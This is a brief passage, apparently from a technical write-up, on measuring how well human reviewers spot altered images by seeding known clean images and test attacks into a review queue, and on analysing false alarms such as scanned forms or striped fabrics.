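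The studies of warned viewers don't show how well people would detect altered images using the shrunken image or the spectrum. An operator could measure this by mixing known clean images and test attacks into the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are. This would give the reviewers' hit rate and false alarm rate, and would show whether working through a queue of suspicious images makes them too ready to confirm a flag. Erbacher argues that false alarms deserve as much analysis as real attacks. If most of them are scanned forms or striped fabrics, for example, the operator can set a separate threshold for those images.
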